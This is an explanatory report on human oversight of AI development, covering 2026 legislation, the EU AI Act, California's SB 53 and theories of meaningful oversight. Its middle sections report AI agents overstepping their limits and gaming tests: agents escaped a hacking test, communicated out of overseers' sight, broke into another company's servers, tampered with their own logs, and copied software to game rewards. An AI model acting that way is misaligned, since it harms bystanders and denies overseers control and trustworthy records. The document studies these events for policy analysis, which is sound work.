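# Human oversight of AI development: what government rules would have to require

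## What do policymakers mean by keeping humans in control of AI?

Human control, or oversight, of artificial intelligence (AI) is the principle that people should decide what AI systems may do and should be able to correct or stop them. Engineers worked on the problem for remote-controlled machines in the 1960s, and diplomats argued about it for weapons in the 2010s. In 2026 it came up repeatedly in American lawmaking, as AI systems did more of the work of building their successors. One California legislator wanted to ensure that "humans remain in control of AI—not the other way around", as quoted at the top of Common Dreams' *California Moves to Rein In Runaway AI Development 'While There's Still Time'* (2026).

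Politicians use similar phrases for quite different policies, as three proposals from 2026 show. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2026) on 17 July, deals with who decides on a lethal strike. Congressman Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving models until a federal agency approves them. Khanna had announced the bill but not yet introduced it when Stan (2026) described it in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* on 29 September. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December, would limit how much computing power companies use for AI that improves AI, as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

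### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The stages of development are research, training, testing, internal use and release, though they overlap a good deal.

In the research stage, staff choose the model's structure, training data and training method. They test these choices on small models first, because small runs are cheap and help to predict how a large one will turn out. The model is a vast set of numbers that start out close to random. During training, the developer's software shows the model text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Tens of thousands of chips may repeat this for months. The resulting model can continue a text but is not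 much use as an assistant, so the developer trains it further. The model answers questions or attempts tasks, people or programs score the results, and the software strengthens whatever scored well.

Programmers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so developers have to test the model to learn how it behaves. They measure what it can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer networks, and look for situations in which it misbehaves. Employees often use the model inside the company before anyone outside can, for instance to write code and run experiments. Development covers everything from the first small experiment to this internal use. Deployment means making the model available to users or putting it to work outside the developer.

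Every stage uses compute, the computing power that goes into training, testing or running a model. Compute appeals to lawmakers because they can measure it. AB 1, another California bill of 7 December 2026, sets its threshold for model size at 10²⁵ operations, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill texts (Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*). A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need more than 300,000 years to perform that many.

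An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by taking actions itself. To fix a fault in a program, for example, an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Agents can use the same skills for AI research, much of which consists of writing code, running it and reading the results. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI would soon be able to advance itself without human involvement, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. If so, this would happen largely during internal use, when a developer uses a new model to work on the next one before releasing it to customers.

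### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most discussions of human control use a few set phrases. A human is *in the loop* if a decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, in effect distinguish the two by asking whether a decision would still be made without the person. If not, the person is a "gate" and in the loop; if so, the person is a "switch" and on the loop.

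The kind of human control can differ from one decision to the next, even within a single system. Baum and Laux imagine a self-driving car whose driver must confirm every lane change (a gate) and can override the choice of route (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to react, though a person may still be able to set its sensitivity beforehand.

*Human in command* is a wider and vaguer phrase. It refers to authority over the system as a whole, including what it is for and whether to use it at all. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, trace the phrase to the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines. They give the example of a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety risks in a clinical trial, but this seems closer to a human in the loop. A military bill from Senator Adam Schiff, quoted in The Debrief's *We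 Must Act Now*, offers a better example. It would have the Pentagon name accountable commanders who keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". These commanders would answer for the whole engagement without having to approve every shot.

These ideas started in engineering. In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, at MIT, studied how an operator on Earth might control a mechanical arm on the Moon. Because of the radio delay, an operator steering the arm directly would have to move it, wait to see the result, and then move it again. They proposed letting the arm carry out short routines by itself while the operator set goals, watched, and took over when something went wrong. They called this supervisory control. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything regardless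 of human input.

Baum and Laux point out that this kind of ranking hides a break between levels 5 and 6. In the later version of the scale, a level 5 computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, while a level 6 computer acts unless the human objects within a limited time. The only difference on the screen may be a countdown, but if the operator is away, the level 6 computer will act without waiting for approval.

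The debate on autonomous weapons turned this engineers' distinction into a political one. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a human was in the loop, on it or out of it, and in the same month the Pentagon adopted a directive that demanded "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British organisation Article 36 began to press for "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the phrase caught on in the United Nations talks on such weapons that opened in Geneva the following year. The phrase includes "meaningful" because a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing else about the target, is in the loop but controls very little. It probably also spread because nobody had defined it precisely, so governments with quite different weapons programmes could all support it. American legislators used it too, in a 2023 bill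 that would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control", as The Verge reported.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts significant decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux argue means instead a person on the loop who is also prepared and able to intervene. Both articles concern systems in use. In the US, the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that its sponsors published for discussion, uses a lack of oversight as one of the ways to define AI. Its definition, as given in Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026),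 includes a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", wording that Congress first used in a 2018 defence law.

### Four demands in the name of control

Terms like "human in the loop" describe a person's position relative to a system that is already running. Baum and Laux deliberately limit them to this use and exclude the developer's design choices. Lawmakers in 2026 also want control over how companies build the systems and how fast, and they use the same terms for all of it. This has led to at least four separate demands.

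In the oldest sense, human control means that a person must approve a particular decision before it takes effect. According to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' announcement, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would bar the American military from letting an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon intentionally kill unless there is "a human decision-maker in the loop" or meaningful human oversight. California's SB 947 would bring a similar requirement to employment law. It would stop employers from firing or disciplining workers solely on the output of an automated system, and would require a human to "corroborate" the output when an employer relied primarily on it, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. As of 15 September 2026, the bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature or veto.

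A power to correct or halt a system requires less daily work from people than approving its actions, because the system runs until someone objects. It depends, however, on someone noticing when to intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical capability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting two other officials. Congress had not passed it by 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress sits.

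Control can also mean that people, rather than AI systems, direct research and decide what the next system will be like. Legislators have found this harder to write into law. PolicyRisk's legislation tracker entry, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, lists the bill of that name, H.R. 10180, as introduced. According to a summary by its sponsor, Congressman George Whitesides, federal evaluators could ask developers how much AI-driven development they do, including estimates for "work completed without human review". The bill would show how much research already goes on without a person checking it, but would not require people to direct that research. It would cover only companies that choose to sign testing agreements with the government, according to a statement from Congressman Pat Harrigan's office, carried by Capitol Releases. Khanna's proposal would more directly forbid models to improve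 themselves, or to change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, without an agency's approval.

Agency approval already falls under the last of the four demands, that public institutions set the limits and the pace. Becker's office calls the Keeping Human Control of AI Act "AI pacing legislation" (Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*). The bill would cap the share of compute that goes into AI research and development. Mowshowitz, who supports it, writes, "The government decides where those limits move over time." Control here means public control over companies at least as much as human control over machines, since a firm could have perfect command of its models and still be moving faster than the law allowed.

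A speaker can move from one demand to another without noticing. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether anyone really wants a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. His worry is about a machine nobody can halt, but the remedy is a public limit on AI development. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced development until a federal regulator has "established clear rules and model review processes". The worry and the remedy may well belong together, but connecting them requires an argument.

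### The executive who signs everything

Suppose an AI company requires an executive to sign off on every training run before it can start. Over a year she signs forty times, each time with a two-page summary in front of her that AI agents wrote. The agents also proposed the changes to the model's structure, picked the data, wrote the code, ran thousands of small experiments and discarded most of them, decided what the model would be rewarded for in training, and designed the tests it would have to pass.

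If control means approval, a human is in control of this company's AI. Baum and Laux state that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine", and the executive is in the loop by any ordinary definition. The company would comply with a law requiring a person to authorise each training run.

If control means the power to halt, the human overseer has it in a qualified sense. She can refuse a run or cancel one halfway, but her only way to tell a bad run from a good one is a summary by the agents whose work she is judging.

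If control means that people direct the research, a person who only approves training runs proposed by AI agents is not in control. She chooses among options the agents wrote, and if she rejects one, they bring her another of their own design. She is still in the loop, because no run starts without her approval. But nobody has to approve the decisions about what the model should learn and how, and nobody watches closely enough to step in. Her signature alone doesn't establish whether her oversight is meaningful or nominal. Oversight is meaningful if she has the information, ability, time and authority to change what happens, and nominal if it exists on paper and changes nothing.

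Public limits are missing altogether. Nobody outside the company had any say in whether there should be forty runs that year or four.

In the reverse of this example, human researchers make every design choice and the executive retires without a successor. People then direct the research, but no single decision needs anyone's approval. If instead the agents return and the state caps the compute they may use, the public has limited the pace of the research, but the agents still make every choice within that limit.

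## How does overseeing the development of AI differ from overseeing its use?

The executive who signs off training runs has a harder job than most people who oversee AI. A loan officer whose bank uses AI to score applications, for example, can see the applicant's income and debts, ask for another payslip, and overrule the score. Applicants know when they have been refused, and can complain or try another bank. After a few years, the bank also knows which borrowers repaid, so it can work out how often it was wrong about the loans it granted.

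A doctor who uses AI to read scans is in a similar position, with higher stakes, because a missed tumour may kill the patient. But the doctor can check the AI's reading against the scan and the patient's history, or get a second opinion, and each mistake harms one patient. If the system keeps making the same mistake across many hospitals, the pattern should eventually show up in their records.

### Decisions before release

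A developer's decisions, including what research to pursue, can affect everything a model does afterwards, often in ways nobody intended. For example, OpenAI trained some of its models to work in teams, so that one agent could delegate work to others. In 2026, agents that were supposed to work alone started finding their own ways to communicate, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes to the team training. Whoever approved the research on teamwork presumably did not foresee this.

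Choosing what to reward in training is difficult because the scoring software may check only the result. OpenAI describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software but instead exploited a flaw in its test environment to access the original, copied it, and received a high reward. This kind of cheating became more common during one training run, and the training reinforced it. OpenAI discovered this by reviewing the records after the model had done serious damage.

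Someone also decides when a training run starts. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the growth of its training, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026). Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and covered only some of the training. No law required OpenAI to do this or set when it should start again.

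Staff then have to choose which internal systems a model may access, a decision that would be routine for the IT department in most companies. A model that helps with research needs to run code and download software, and every permission adds to the damage it could do if it misbehaved.

Outsiders usually see only the last decision, whether to release the model. By then the company may have been using it internally for some time. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). A company can also keep a model to itself permanently.

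| | Use: a loan refusal or a diagnosis | Development: a training run or an internal test |
|---|---|---|
| What people oversee | One output about one person | The research, rewards, permissions and timing that shape a model, and how the model behaves in tests |
| Who oversees it | A loan officer or doctor, with regulators and courts behind them | The developer's own staff, and outsiders mostly by invitation |
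| How often decisions come | Many a day, most of them alike | A few large ones a year, often without precedent, and a great many small ones that software may take |
| Who is affected | The applicant or patient, who usually learns of the decision | Everyone who later uses the model, and bystanders who may not know that the work is going on |
| Whether an error can be undone | Often for a loan, sometimes not for a diagnosis | Staff can stop a run or delete a model, but they may not find a bad habit it has learned, and they cannot undo a break-in |
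| What the overseer can know | The facts of the case and often, later, the outcome | Test results and activity logs, for a system whose abilities nobody fully knows yet |

An important difference is how often decisions are made. A bank that decides ten thousand loans can measure its error rate and adjust, but a company that starts five large training runs a year, each with a new method, has very little to measure. Development and use overlap when a company uses its own unreleased model. An employee who has the model write code is a user of it while the company is still developing it. Much of the legal argument in 2026 is about this overlap.

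### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it ran the test without the filters that keep its public models from attempting dangerous hacking. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August, played a smaller part.

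Some of the problems in the test may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for ways to cheat. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups invited by OpenAI, identified 1,200 agents that had sent each other 70,000 messages. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring software would accept, but kept going because they expected a stricter check, which OpenAI was not running.

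The first signs had come two months earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents, and late that month a team at OpenAI saw agents using their own message board and breaking the rules by accessing the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the message board and decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity took down an internal service. The security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the problem did not know what the message board was or why it mattered.

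The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, still without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and found on 20 July that its own agents were the attackers. It said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's staff were on the loop for all of this, since they were monitoring the system and could have stopped it. But those who looked at the June alert thought it was harmless, and the people who decided in July to carry on were not the ones who had noticed the odd behaviour in May. OpenAI's staff had never seen a case like this, whereas a loan officer puzzled by an odd case can compare it with thousands of ordinary ones.

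It took weeks to establish even why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said at first that they were looking for the test's solutions. In August, METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and had mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. This investigation was itself limited, with three people at OpenAI for a total of six days, looking mostly at a single week of events.

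OpenAI deactivated the research model and delayed some training. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, sent both companies formal questions the same month. It was still assessing the replies on 6 December and might open formal proceedings in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

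On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a state law, in effect since 1 January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

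LASST had to use a hacking law because product rules barely apply here. Such rules usually concern what a company sells, to whom and for what purpose. OpenAI had not sold the research model to anyone, and Hugging Face was a bystander, not a customer. A product rule might have required safety filters, but OpenAI had deliberately left them off to see what the models could do without them. Product rules also tend to rely on testing before sale, and in this case the test caused the harm.

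*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds similar problems in the EU's AI Act even for agents already in use. The paper argues that the Act assumes a system has clear bounds when deployed, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each duty belongs to a clearly identified party. The agents at OpenAI went outside their bounds, became more dangerous as they shared discoveries, and took instructions from one another.

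### What the EU AI Act reaches before release

The AI Act explicitly exempts much AI research and development. Under Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI before it reaches the market or goes into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

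Lawyers and officials disagree about what this means for an agent that escapes. According to Bot Mutiny, Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to developing and testing models. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission went further in its answer to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, saying that internal use, including this kind of testing, might itself count as placing a model on the market, and that officials would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

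On the wording alone, Scannell seems to have the better argument about the testing itself, since Article 2(8) names testing. The exception for real-world tests doesn't obviously help the Commission, because the Act defines these as tests run outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had meant its test to stay inside. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, also has a point when he tells MLex that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent loose in the real world. The people who drafted the research exemption probably weren't thinking of a break-in at another company.

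The unnamed official's interpretation would settle who is responsible for an escape but do little to prevent one. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is good, but it suggests a stricter rule than the official's, because governments regulate how laboratories handle dangerous viruses before one escapes.

Once a company has put a general-purpose model on the market, the Act also applies to how the model was developed. Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, lists the duties, which have applied since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of what it trained the model on. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The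 Commission counts loss of control among these risks, according to Fortune (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate companies, order corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

These duties offer a way around the exemption. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office asks developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The risk-assessment argument looks easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, than for the research model that led the attack.

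Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use at all. The best textual argument that it does may be the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose" (SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*). A company that gives its own staff in Dublin an AI agent to write code has arguably put that agent into service. But the definition covers AI systems, not the models inside them, and does not address use by staff in San Francisco. The Act's preamble (as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds a little support for coverage, since it keeps an AI system used for research under the Act unless it was built solely for scientific research. An agent would therefore not be exempt just because its job was to improve other AI.

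The focus on the market can also produce odd results for small developers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who post their models online alongside a paper, as many do, may come under the Act. A university group that publishes a small model could then have legal duties that a large company avoids by not releasing a far more dangerous one.

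### California's SB 53 and "no meaningful human oversight"

California's SB 53 explicitly covers the internal use of AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final version shortly before it passed, sets out those duties.

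A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use.

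The law therefore covers a model that no customer has used, but it mainly requires descriptions. According to the committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when a company "deploys" it, meaning makes it available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally for years without publishing a report. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits and made the summaries on internal use confidential, so the public cannot check whether a company's account of its own risks is reliable.

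The definition of catastrophic risk mentions human oversight. It covers the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident involving one of a few kinds of behaviour. One kind is a model carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

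SB 53 mentions meaningful oversight when describing a danger, but it doesn't define such oversight or require anyone to provide it. The wording gives a company some reason to argue that whatever oversight it had was meaningful, because an attack under meaningful oversight would fall outside this part of the definition. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alert and let the test continue. The Act gives no way to decide whether someone who had the power to stop the test, but misunderstood what it was doing, provided meaningful oversight. A company could not escape the law altogether by arguing that its oversight was meaningful, since a model "evading the control" of its developer is another of the listed behaviours.

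The size of the harm would matter more in the Hugging Face case. The break-in was a cyberattack that no human directed, but nobody was hurt and the reported damage is far below a billion dollars. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovery, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The case might better fit another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That category excludes deception the developer was testing for. OpenAI's agents did tamper with the logs of their own actions, and the test was about hacking rather than deception, but lawyers could still dispute whether the risk was "materially" higher. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a company with poor monitoring also has longer to report an incident.

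### If the rules for use were good enough

There is a reasonable case for regulating only use. AI mostly harms people when someone uses it on them, and a regulator can check loan decisions far more easily than a research programme. A developer that cannot sell an unsafe model has a good reason to build a safe one. Rules for research may also burden people whose work harms nobody, as the example of the academics suggests. Ordinary law already applies to research, so if an experiment breaks into someone's computers, the victim can go to court.

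Much of this is right for loans and diagnoses. A developer doesn't know where a bank will set its cut-off score, or whether a hospital gives its doctors time to look at the scans themselves, so rules about training could not replace rules about how banks and hospitals use AI. The EU's rules for such uses have also been delayed. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight under Article 14, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Someone who thinks that use causes most of the harm could fairly say that lawmakers should put those rules into effect first.

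But the argument depends on harm reaching people through a product. Hugging Face never bought or used the research model, and OpenAI never planned to sell it, so the prospect of losing customers gave OpenAI little reason to make that model safe. Lagodinsky told MLex that the risk "materializes with technological availability", meaning that a model can be dangerous as soon as it exists.

Customers also cannot check everything that matters about the products they do buy. A hospital can test a model on its own scans before trusting it, but it cannot tell whether training rewarded the model for cheating when a task was too hard. Even OpenAI, which had all the records, did not discover this about its own model until August.

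Ordinary law fills some of this gap, but it applies after the damage is done. The California statute that LASST invokes applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission. The newer law stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but it doesn't seem to settle what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If a court instead accepted that OpenAI knew nothing until 20 July, and treated that as a defence, companies would have a legal reason to monitor their agents less.

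A defender of use-only rules could argue that they should also cover a company's internal use of its models. This would cover much of the Hugging Face case, and SB 53 already partly does it. But the regulator would then have to look inside the company before there was any product, which concedes most of the case for overseeing development. The rules would still leave out the decisions to train agents for teamwork, to reward a copied answer and to start the next run, all of which came before anyone used the model.

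## What makes human oversight meaningful?

SB 53 refers to meaningful human oversight without defining it, so a court would have to work out what the words require. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have proposed definitions, mostly for systems already in use, such as weapons and software that ranks job applicants. They agree that a person's presence is not enough, but they disagree about whether to judge oversight mainly by the person or by the whole system the person belongs to.

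### Four conditions for the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this reliably only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They call such oversight "effective", and use the word as a synonym for "meaningful".

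*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power a person needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot needs a stop button, while a university that uses AI to assess applicants may only need staff who can disregard its output and report problems to the supplier. A broken stop button, or an objection that the organisation routinely ignores, is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option" and gives no real power. A worker who can halt a whole production line does have real power over it, even if halting it would be expensive. Pseudo-options may be hard to tell apart from unattractive options in practice, because some options have such bad consequences for the people who use them that nobody ever does.

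*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. The overseer need not know much else. OpenAI's on-call staff had the power to stop the hacking test in June 2026, but they apparently lacked epistemic access, since they did not see why the agents' message board mattered.

*Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. Drunk or sleep-deprived overseers lack it, and a sober, rested person with a very dull job may lack it too. If someone watches a fleet of driverless cars and nothing happens for hours, their mind will wander, and that is more the fault of whoever designed the job than of the person watching. Even a reflex can count as self-controlled, as when a worker slams the stop button to save a colleague.

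An overseer with *fitting intentions* wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could have all the necessary power and knowledge but use them to mark down applicants he dislikes. Conflicts of interest are probably more common. A personnel manager may have to find the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. An overseer who has to file a report after every override may also stop overriding the software to avoid the paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to keep people with bad intentions out of the role, but suggests that more satisfying work would make good intentions more likely.

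Too little time undermines at least two of these conditions, although time is not a separate condition on this account. A person with a few seconds to react cannot learn much about the situation, and an override available for only a split second is effectively useless.

Sterz and colleagues say that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A company therefore cannot fairly blame an overseer who had no real choice. Overseers themselves seem to feel less responsible in that position. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw less of a link between their own actions and a drone crash, than those who had such a choice.

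The definition deliberately doesn't specify how much power or knowledge an overseer needs, because effectiveness comes in degrees and the same overseer might be good enough for one system but not for another. That is sensible in a philosophical definition, but a regulator would still have to decide how much of each to require for a given system.

### Two conditions for the system

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), writing about autonomous weapons in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wanted to give "meaningful human control" the detailed theory it lacked. They point out that a person in the loop may control one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. They look at the whole system, including the people who designed it.

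Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw their theory from the debate on free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Suppose an agoraphobic man sees someone in the street who needs help. He knows he ought to go out, but his phobia would keep him inside however strong the reason to leave. His behaviour comes from his own mind, but he does not control it in the sense that responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn these two requirements into conditions that engineers can design for.

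They call the first condition *tracking*. The system has to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that it would have behaved differently if either had been different. Their example for facts is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of control unless the tests also vary the things that ought to change the answer. OpenAI's training had a similar flaw when it rewarded copied software as highly as it would have rewarded honest work.

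The other condition, *tracing*, requires that people can trace any outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who understood the system well enough to be responsible. That person need not have been in control when the harm occurred. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight that the collision-avoidance system will allow the right response in an emergency. If the pilot could not have found a problem with the system, responsibility may pass to the designers, who have a duty to make such checks possible.

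The tracing condition covers a system's development as well as its use, which makes it useful for judging AI companies. An executive who approves a training run without understanding it is easy to identify afterwards but does not satisfy the condition, which requires someone who understood the run.

Tracking's proponents acknowledge that it requires the system to respond to human reasons without specifying whose, and that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. A model that faithfully served its developer against everyone else's interests might meet this requirement.

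### Taking part in a decision and correcting it

Baum and Laux call the role of a human in the loop (a "gate") *constitutive*, because the person's act is part of the decision. They call the role of a human on the loop (a "switch") *corrective*. They argue that oversight is always corrective, so a person whose approval is a step in the process does not become an overseer by clicking "approve". They define an overseer as someone who is prepared to monitor the system, and is in a position to do so and to intervene, in order to substantially reduce its risks.

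The same person can have both roles, but the roles conflict. A loan officer who has to approve a hundred AI recommendations a day gets used to them, which makes it harder to notice when they get worse. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else review the overall pattern, or having the software show officers where their judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

They also worry about overseers who have learned to judge cases the way the system does. They imagine an intensive care doctor who has worked for years with software that predicts which patients will deteriorate. She can override it, but her sense of which cases are dangerous now comes partly from the software, so she may miss the same cases it does. Sterz and colleagues mention a partial remedy: having people reach their own view of a case before they see the system's output.

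The claim that oversight is always corrective seems too strong. Most people would say that a judge oversees the police when they need her to sign a warrant before they can search a house, even though she approves the search in advance rather than correcting it afterwards. She oversees them because she can ask for more evidence, can refuse, and doesn't work for them. But the distinction between approval and correction still explains why lawmakers cannot create oversight just by requiring a signature.

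### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(4) lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". For a bank that scores loan applicants with AI, they would come to roughly this:

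| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it might mean at the bank | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the model has seen few self-employed applicants, and noticing if refusals suddenly rise | Epistemic access |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough | Looking again at a score that seems obviously right | Self-control and epistemic access |
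| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 70 is a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants | Epistemic access |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Granting a loan despite a low score | Causal power |
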